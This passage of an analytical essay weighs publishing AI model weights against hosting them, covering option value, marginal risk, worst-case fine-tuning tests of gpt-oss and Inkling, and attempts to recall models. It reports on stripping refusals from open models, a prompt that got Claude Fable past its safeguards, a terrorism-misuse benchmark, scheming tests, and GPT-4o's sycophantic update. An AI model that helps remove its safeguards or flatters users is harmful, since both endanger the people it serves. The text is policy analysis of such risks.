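E means the average over what the developer might learn, and max means the best available choice. A hosting developer that ignored the new knowledge would publish in the second period, for an average of 10 − 6 = 4. A developer that used it would publish a harmless model and withdraw a harmful one, for an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value is the difference, 5. It can never be negative, because the developer can always ignore what it learns.

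Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that an irreversible action can still be the best one, and that irreversibility is only one more disadvantage to weigh against it. In the example, publishing at once becomes the best plan if the chance that the model is harmful falls below 4%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely for a real model, and an error in the estimate may matter more than the option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forest in Costa Rica which similarly found that option value mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's more conventional benefits correctly.

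The argument for waiting also assumes that the developer will learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann contrast a forest, where scientists can study the plants without felling the trees, with an offshore oil field, where a company may have to drill to find out what is there. AI models resemble both. A host can watch how customers misuse a model, and testers can remove the safeguards from a copy in a laboratory, but neither fully shows what thousands of people would do with private copies over several years. If only publishing the weights can reveal that, hosting the model first doesn't help the developer predict it, and the case for hosting has to rest on its safeguards.

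Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where warming continues while governments wait for better science. People who value open models as a check on concentrated power could say the same of AI, because if a few companies entrench themselves while everyone else waits, their position may also be hard to undo.

### Hadley's argument about terrorists

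Some researchers doubt that AI will transform terrorism, arguing that terrorists favour tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but thinks it makes open-weight models stripped of their safeguards more worrying. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counterterrorism journal, he argues that such a model on private hardware has all those qualities. The user also needs no account, nobody logs or filters the conversation, and no provider can cut off access.

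"Cheap" and "simple" describe small models better than the most capable ones. Hadley accepts that an individual can't run a model with 2.8 trillion weights at home, but he calls this a logistics barrier. Someone with enough resources could host a copy stripped of its refusals in a permissive country and offer it as a service. Users would again have accounts, and the operator could keep logs, but an operator who advertised a model that never refuses would have little reason to give those logs to the police.

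Hadley worries most about people who radicalise themselves online. Over a long exchange, a model can correct such a person's misunderstandings, weaken their hesitation and treat their plan as serious. He thinks these small nudges add up, even if the model never provides a decisive secret. His organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. He does not say how many involved open-weight models, so the count shows that terrorists use AI but not that they prefer downloadable models.

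Tech Against Terrorism built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure how readily models help. Its pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. The team put text requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. It varied the stated purpose of the requests between harmful, neutral and research. It tried each prompt once, and did not follow up on refusals or use tricks to get round them. It judged uplift by comparing answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

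| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that refused fully | 57% |
| Responses that gave a warning and then the content | 15% |
| Responses that gave real help beyond a web search | about a third |
| Compliance when the stated purpose was harmful | 17% |
| Compliance when the stated purpose was research | 42% |
| Compliance by two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley infers that developers built the refusals around the questions they expected. Among models with their refusals intact, he found that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

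Hadley treats the figures as lower bounds, because an ordinary user who meets a refusal will rephrase the request. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to help, at least with the kinds of misuse tested, but not for harm, since nobody acted on the answers. Two stripped models are also a small sample. The pilot could not test Hadley's point about accounts and logs. A terrorist who poses as a researcher on a hosted model may well get an answer, but he leaves a record. How useful that record is depends on how often the provider notices it and acts, which the pilot did not measure.

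Hadley writes that none of this is a case against publishing weights, and that the future of AI probably depends on open models. He wants developers to try to remove the refusals from their own models before release and to publish the results. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he says, the right response may be a controlled release or none. But he also believes that people can probably remove the refusals from every open-weight model. Together, these views would put the open release of every highly capable model in doubt until someone finds a way to prevent that removal, which brings him closer to withholding weights than his praise for open models suggests.

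### Rare intentions among many users

Supporters of withholding also argue that among very many users, someone will intend harm even if such intent is rare, and that person can keep trying. Shevlane and Dafoe say that developers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable, and Seger and colleagues point out that an attacker may need to find only one critical flaw to disrupt infrastructure.

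Suppose ten million people have a stripped model and one in a million of them, ten people in total, wants to commit mass murder with its help. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each person tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If each tries a hundred times, it is over 99.99%. If the same ten people each had one hosted account instead, the chance by the account formula from the previous section would be about 11% with a host that catches 90% of failures, and about 39% with a host that catches 20%. The comparison gets worse for open weights over time, because the file cannot be recalled and somebody who forms the intention in five years can still use it.

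The near-certainty of a success depends on attempts being independent and easy to repeat. If laboratory work limits each person to three attempts, the ten make thirty in total, and the chance of a success falls to 26%. If the model lacks an ability that the task requires, all ten will fail however often they try. The near-certainty also depends on the ten having the patience and skill to continue, and on nobody, including the police, stopping them first. These assumptions are often plausible for software attacks, but for biological weapons the least plausible is that each person could easily make a hundred attempts.

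### Whether a withheld capability stays withheld

The weakest part of the case for withholding is the assumption that nobody else will publish a similar model. In the two-period example, let r be the chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model at the start of the second period. If the original model is harmful, withdrawing it at that point fails to prevent the second period's harm with probability r. This reduces the expected value of both hosting throughout and staged release by 0.1 × 60 × r = 6r. Leaving aside any benefits of the rival's model, hosting throughout is worth 9.2 − 6r, which is better than publishing at once only if r is below 20%. The staged release is worth 11 − 6r, which is better than publishing at once only if r is below 50%.

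The record suggests that r is high. Students reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An article in Lawfare notes that even weaker open models already speed up the work of expert attackers. Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were online.

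Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a developer should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse its own release by pointing to the next one. In the example, r is high when developers expect each other to publish, which gives each a reason to publish too, and low when they expect each other to wait, in which case each does better by waiting. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and a shared rule could move the field from publishing to waiting.

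Supporters can also reply that a temporary delay is worth having. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about AI systems seizing control, where a lead of about six months would give time for warning. It treats misuse by people as more troubling. In the two-period example, if a rival is certain to publish halfway through the second period, withdrawing a harmful model prevents harm of 30 instead of 60, and the staged release is worth the same as publishing at once. A shorter delay would favour publishing at once, unless defenders used the time to reduce the harm that followed.

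The reply about a shared rule is stronger in principle, since few organisations can afford to train a leading model. But it requires competitors in the United States and China to withhold weights together, and Shevlane and Dafoe offer no way to make them do so. Z.ai helped write guidelines that describe publication as irreversible, and in the same year it planned to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for only about two weeks.

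## The case for judging a release by what it adds

If equally dangerous models are already public, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of releasing it. Many researchers therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. On this view, being unable to recall a model matters only if its release adds a danger that might later give someone reason to recall it. Some supporters of open models go further and argue that publication makes people safer, because it helps those who defend computer systems and stops a few companies from controlling AI.

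### Measuring what a release adds

If Wikipedia already describes a dangerous virus accurately, a language model that does the same adds nothing. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this point into a six-step method for assessing misuse, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. The table applies the steps to two kinds of misuse as they stood in early 2024.

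| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and simpler AI tools exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
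| Describe existing defences | Defenders use layered security and the same automated tools | Platforms can take images down |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, some from models tuned to depict a particular person |
| Ask how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone, though platforms can act against distribution |
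| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in sexual imagery, so their method can count against openness. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their method's six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Without calling those six wrong, they judged them insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but this lack of evidence doesn't show that the models were safe. The low rating for finding software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, which people now dispute.

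NTIA adopted the idea in its July 2024 report and counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. First, open-weight models must pose more of the risk than closed models do. Second, they must pose more of it than smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines. Third, future releases must pose more of it than models whose weights are already public. Based on the evidence it had, NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government monitor the risks but not restrict the open weights then available.

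These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a new open model is as good at hacking as a closed model whose host catches most misuse. Publishing it adds a lot of risk compared with the closed model, because attackers can now retry unobserved. But if an equally capable open model is already public, publishing the new one adds almost none. NTIA requires all three conditions, so under its definition the added risk in that case is almost none, despite the difference from the closed model.

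NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release.

### When the harm would happen anyway

In the two-period example from the previous section, hosting did better than publishing at once because the developer could withdraw a model that proved harmful. Now suppose other public models would cause the same harm anyway, with a total expected harm of 12 over the two periods. Withdrawing the model would not prevent any of that harm, so the developer may as well keep it available.

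| Plan | Value if withdrawal stops the harm | Value if the harm happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 8 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Host throughout | 9.2 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Host, then publish | 11 | 18 − 12 = 6 |

Publishing at once goes from the worst plan to the best. People suffer as much harm as before, but they now suffer it under every plan, so the plans differ only in their benefits.

Most real releases probably fall between these two cases. Suppose the release is responsible for a share s of the harm and the rest would happen anyway. Leaving out the harm that would happen anyway, publishing at once is worth 20 − 12s, and hosting the model first and publishing it only if it proves harmless is worth 17 − 6s. Publishing at once is the best plan when s is below 50%. A developer therefore doesn't have to show that its model adds no danger, though the break-even point depends on the example's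 invented numbers.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company asked about the larger model before releasing it. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the second question concerns marginal risk, because the High limit is supposed to hold whatever other developers have published.

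Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Attackers can remove a model's refusals, so they thought measuring how often the released model refused would be misleading. Instead, they acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not have built it. They removed its refusals and used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

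The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally did better than the open models, though often by little. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

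Retraining improved the model's hacking much less. Its scores on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that the model had not reached High, and the company published it.

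The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added in biology, because the team did not retrain the rival models in the same way. But the fairly small training dataset and the model's simple tools could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 also leaves out the consequences of a failed misuse attempt. To estimate what a determined attacker could get from o3 in biology, the team used a version that doesn't refuse. But a real attacker who works around o3's safeguards can still lose an account and leave a record, so a hosted model can pose less risk than a downloaded one with the same score.

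Wallace and colleagues did consider retries, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional contest problems. They thought well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve beyond the data.

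A worst-case test also goes out of date, as the gains from Z.ai's later post-training suggest. OpenAI's best methods in 2025 barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Newer methods might improve it more, though the model's size and original training may limit the gain.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's example when it published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

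The company tested the models in three ways. Its own staff tested them for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, for general misuse, and for how they responded to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested its abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous abilities on them.

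The outside testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what open models already allowed. The versions without refusals gave no new help with hacking or weapons and remained comparable to other open models. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk".

This test was weaker than OpenAI's in one respect, because Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at the dangerous tasks themselves. The company's post doesn't include scores, so readers can't judge how close the "comparable" results were. But Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing harmful ability easier to use, which could add risk even if the model didn't outscore its rivals.

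### The rising baseline

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds no more than 5% to the danger from public models. Fifteen releases at that limit would double the danger, even though nobody had approved a doubling. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern about releases like their own, and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

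The marginal test also gives the least cautious developer great influence over what others can release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's model, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete software exploits by itself. Once Z.ai had published the weights, other developers could release models of similar ability and truthfully say that their models added little. A company that would have failed the test in July could pass it in September without making its model any safer.

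NTIA anticipated this objection, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Thinking Machines likewise calls a finding that a model doesn't extend dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

Defenders of marginal risk can answer that the test correctly measures what a single developer's release will change. If the harm will happen anyway, withholding the model protects nobody. On this view, the accumulation of small steps is a problem for governments, which can look at the whole series of releases. That seems right, but it means developers can't rely on marginal risk alone unless somebody else is tracking the total risk. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

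The obvious remedy is a fixed threshold, like OpenAI's High level, above which a developer would not publish a model, whatever its rivals had done. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices beyond the help they would otherwise have. But if that baseline includes the latest open models, the threshold rises with every release. A developer can keep it fixed by comparing its model with the tools available on a particular date.

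Even a well-chosen threshold works only if all the leading developers respect it. Once one of them releases a model above the threshold, the others prevent little harm by staying below it.

Defences may also improve from one release to the next. The calculation of 15 releases assumes they don't, but Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to predict how defenders will respond, including by using the new models themselves. If defences improved as fast as the models, the total danger would stay the same.

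Astral Codex Ten argues that society can wait to see the damage from criminal hacking before it acts. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, and the post predicts that open models will add some billions of dollars in losses. An AI takeover, by contrast, might come without warning. Waiting is reasonable if the damage builds gradually, but a government can then stop only future releases, so its response has to allow for further damage from models that are already public.

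### What defenders gain from private retries

Open weights also let defenders retry privately. A security engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software makes requests much like an attacker's. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model's host may struggle to tell the two apart. The host may then refuse her requests or close her account by mistake. With a downloaded model, she can keep trying after failed attempts and keep unreleased code inside the company.

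Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each search by a model has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. An attacker needs only one flaw, and 30 searches have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose the program's maintainers first search 300 times and fix everything they find. About one flaw remains on average, and the attacker's 30 searches have only a 23% chance of finding any. If the maintainers search 1,000 times, that chance falls below 0.1%.

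Easy retries can help defenders more than attackers, because maintainers who keep searching may eventually run out of flaws to fix. This advantage depends on the maintainers searching first, fixing flaws quickly and having tools as good as the attacker's. If both sides download the model on the same day, the attacker finds a first flaw after five or six searches on average, when the maintainers have hardly begun.

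Defenders also benefit from downloaded models because no provider can take them away. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how, in June 2026, the White House placed export controls covering all foreign nationals on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found compliance so complicated that it withdrew both models. Defenders who relied on them lost access, but could still use any open-weight models they had downloaded.

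### Saxe's argument for arming defenders

Even before that order, few defenders could use Mythos. Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Fasano and colleagues, the programme's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In mid-2026, the security specialist Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such restrictions were aimed at the wrong model.

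Saxe wrote that hosted models had been risky for attackers, because even if they obtained fake accounts and got the model to help, the provider could later find their methods and targets in its logs. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, since a group could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. Meanwhile most defenders couldn't use Mythos, although it ran on servers where Anthropic's staff watched for misuse around the clock. Saxe wanted as many defenders and security companies as possible to be able to use the best models, even if attackers sometimes got hosted access too.

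In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe explains why he expects defenders to gain more than attackers. Defenders are already losing. When the companies he worked for tested their own security, the testers succeeded alarmingly often, and security teams have more known weaknesses than they have time to fix. AI agents could supply the missing labour. Attackers have less need of help finding new flaws because, as Saxe points out in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, many of them get in with stolen passwords or flaws that are already public.

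He also appeals to history. Governments tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and people later raised similar fears about Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. Each time, he says, those who thought wide access would help defenders won the argument and were right.

Saxe's main evidence is that AI had produced no surge in successful attacks by June 2026. But he believes that providers' logs helped keep attackers from using capable AI agents until GLM-5.2 appeared. If he is right about the logs, the lack of a surge before June is weak evidence of what attackers will do with private copies. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence justified it.

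Much of his argument supports wide hosted access as well as it supports published weights. A defender with a monitored account can search for flaws just as well, as long as the host doesn't refuse the work or withdraw the model. The case for open weights is stronger if attackers will get the same abilities anyway. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that this has already happened.

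### Spreading power

Only the developer of a closed model decides what the model may do. Open models let other people make that decision differently, which Kapoor and colleagues count as a benefit. They also expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build on AI. Thinking Machines adds that without strong open models, expertise in training AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern AI.

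The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied this argument to security in an April 2026 Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He wrote that the world couldn't keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. He warned that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology to another country that built them.

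Companies with closed models have a financial reason to favour such a ban. Lawfare cites an anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, who said that the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. One anonymous source is weak evidence of how often they lobby.

Publishing weights spreads only part of this power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing, which people still need to run very large models. The argument requires that capable open models exist, but not that every developer publish its best model immediately. A model published six months late still gives people an alternative to the closed companies, though a weaker one.

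### Lambert's claim about an open-weight Mythos

Lambert gave practical reasons for calm in the same April post. He wrote that open models took 6 to 18 months to match a closed model's abilities, which left time to prepare. He guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 data-centre chips and cost around $10,000 a day, so publishing one would not let just anyone misuse it. He accepted, however, that hacking might make it morally doubtful to publish models above some level of capability.

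By October, Lambert was more confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a passage from a few weeks earlier in which he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a release would have caused more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

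Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, which he judged had reached the level of Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month with little public sign that much had changed. The comparison is reasonable, since Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert added that opponents of open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented harm from current models, and that this prediction looked likely to be wrong.

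Then disclosures of critical software flaws surged. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the passage but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He said he should have defined "fine". He now thought the software industry faced a forced and expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had described this in measured terms. He thought "fine" would still seem a suitable word to people who already expected a difficult period.

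He still argued that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it. That takes work, but criminals already get people to click links every day, so this step protects users less than the difficulty of finding the flaw once did.

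A month without visible disaster is also weak evidence that a release is safe. Investigators may discover a break-in without learning which model helped, and patient attackers might spend that month on failed attempts that nobody else notices.

Even a longer calm after the release of GLM-5.3 would not show what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that leaks from leading AI companies are the real danger, because developers publish open models only after testing them, and after similarly capable hosted models have been available for some time. The accident that Lambert imagined would have been such a leak. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the members of Project Glasswing had been searching for flaws with Mythos for several months. If Mythos's weights had become public in April, attackers could have started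 searching at about the same time as the defenders.

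## What recall has meant in practice

The case for withholding weights assumes that a host can withdraw a dangerous model and that nobody can withdraw a published one. Since 2023, companies have tried several times to withdraw both hosted and published models. The hosts succeeded within days. In the best-known cases involving published weights, copies stayed in circulation, though withdrawal sometimes made them harder to find.

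### Withdrawing a hosted model

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a host places ahead of every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

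OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI found the problem after watching real users for two days. The option-value argument for hosting depends on a developer learning from real use in this way while it can still reverse its decision.

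*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reversal with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. That would matter less for a fault like GPT-4o's, since most people with a downloaded copy would presumably have welcomed a less flattering version, but criminals would keep the old file if it had an ability they wanted.

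In June 2026 the US government forced a withdrawal. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Most of the dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

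| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
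| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

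Two weeks later, the department sent a letter that allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter did not mention any change for Fable, which stayed off for 19 days in all.

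Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Every Fable user got the new filter at once, whether or not they wanted it.

It is less clear that the shutdown itself protected anyone. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including its older Claude Opus 4.6, and all eight could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone with suitable hardware could probably have done the same with a downloaded model from 16 June. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The order did keep Mythos 5's greater abilities away from anyone who might have found a broader way past Fable's safeguards, though no tester had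 found one.

### Withdrawing a published model

Meta intended to share LLaMA's weights only with approved researchers. It began doing so on 24 February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the file soon spread by torrent. Torrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. On 20 March a representative of Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub (2023) applied it to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders. The notice could remove pages from GitHub, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

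In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. The team publicly apologised for accidentally missing a required test for toxic output, Android Authority reported. Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, put WizardLM-2 online at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, so its customers could use the model without finding a copy. Nobody had shown the model to be dangerous, but a developer that discovered a serious danger just as quickly would also have been too late to recall its model.

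Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had long been public when Runway, the company that created it, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Its training data included images of child sexual abuse, and offenders were using the model to make more. Runway removed it after a group of AI safety specialists asked Hugging Face why it was hosting the model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the month before its removal. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of work it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Another model-sharing site, Civitai, went on offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it.

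Microsoft tried again to recall a model in 2025, this time because of actual misuse. On 25 August it published VibeVoice-TTS, which could generate up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. Eleven days later it removed the code after finding people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Users had already made backups, and one had put the model back on Hugging Face.

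Civitai's own removal was far larger. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to imitate real people, which users had used to create sexual images without consent. It then deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised to save the models and had uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the number deleted. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, and built a separate website where people could look up the originals. People may have saved many others elsewhere.

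These cases probably make copies look more durable than they usually are, because all of them involve models that many people wanted. If a developer withdraws an obscure model that nobody has saved, the model may well disappear without any press coverage.

Even an incomplete withdrawal can be worth something. In the earlier two-period example, publishing at once was worth 8, hosting throughout was worth 9.2, and a staged release, in which the developer hosts the model first and publishes it only if it proves harmless, was worth 11. Suppose a developer publishes at once, finds after the first period that the model is harmful, and gets it delisted. Delisting prevents a share d of the second period's harm and loses the same share of that period's benefits. Since the model has a 10% chance of being harmful, delisting reduces expected harm by 6d and expected benefits by d, so publishing at once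 is then worth 8 + 5d. This equals the value of hosting throughout if d is 24%, and that of the staged release if d is 60%.

Nobody has measured d. It is probably high for people who would have used a model on a whim, and close to zero for anyone who has already saved a copy. The value of delisting therefore depends on which group would have done more of the harm.

### Delisting

The formula c/p for the average cost of a success leaves out the cost of getting a working copy of the model. If that cost is F, the average total is F + c/p. Suppose finding a delisted model takes an evening, which the person values at $100, and each attempt then costs $1. Someone who would have tried once out of curiosity now pays $101 instead of $1 and may not bother. But someone working on a task with p = 0.001 will hardly notice the extra $100, because they already expected to pay $1,000.

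Delisting raises F but doesn't change c or p. Hugging Face has rarely delisted models stripped of their refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader was still offering another stripped GLM-5.3, and other uploaders on the site were openly advertising their models as built for attacks.

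Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one such model and left others. Some cases are hard to judge, because a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for crime. The developer of one popular stripping tool says that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine", and a security engineer whose legitimate requests are often refused might want such a model. Models advertised for attacks are easier to judge, and Hugging Face could remove them under its existing policy. But their makers could then give them less conspicuous names, as Civitai's users did.

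Civitai's users found their saved models by file fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Hosting sites could use the same fingerprints to block exact copies of a banned model, but changing even one weight slightly gives the file a new fingerprint.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but still objects to a popular site offering stripped models to everyone. His objection seems right, though limited. Delisting stripped models takes little effort and keeps them away from people who would not have looked far for one, but it does not stop someone who keeps trying after many failed attempts.

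### Refusing service and enforcing licences

A company that runs models for customers can affect misuse attempts directly by filtering requests, turning customers away or no longer offering a model. This power is separate from delisting. Civitai dropped Stability AI's main image models from its online generator, along with 563 models derived from them, but people could still download the derived models and run them elsewhere.

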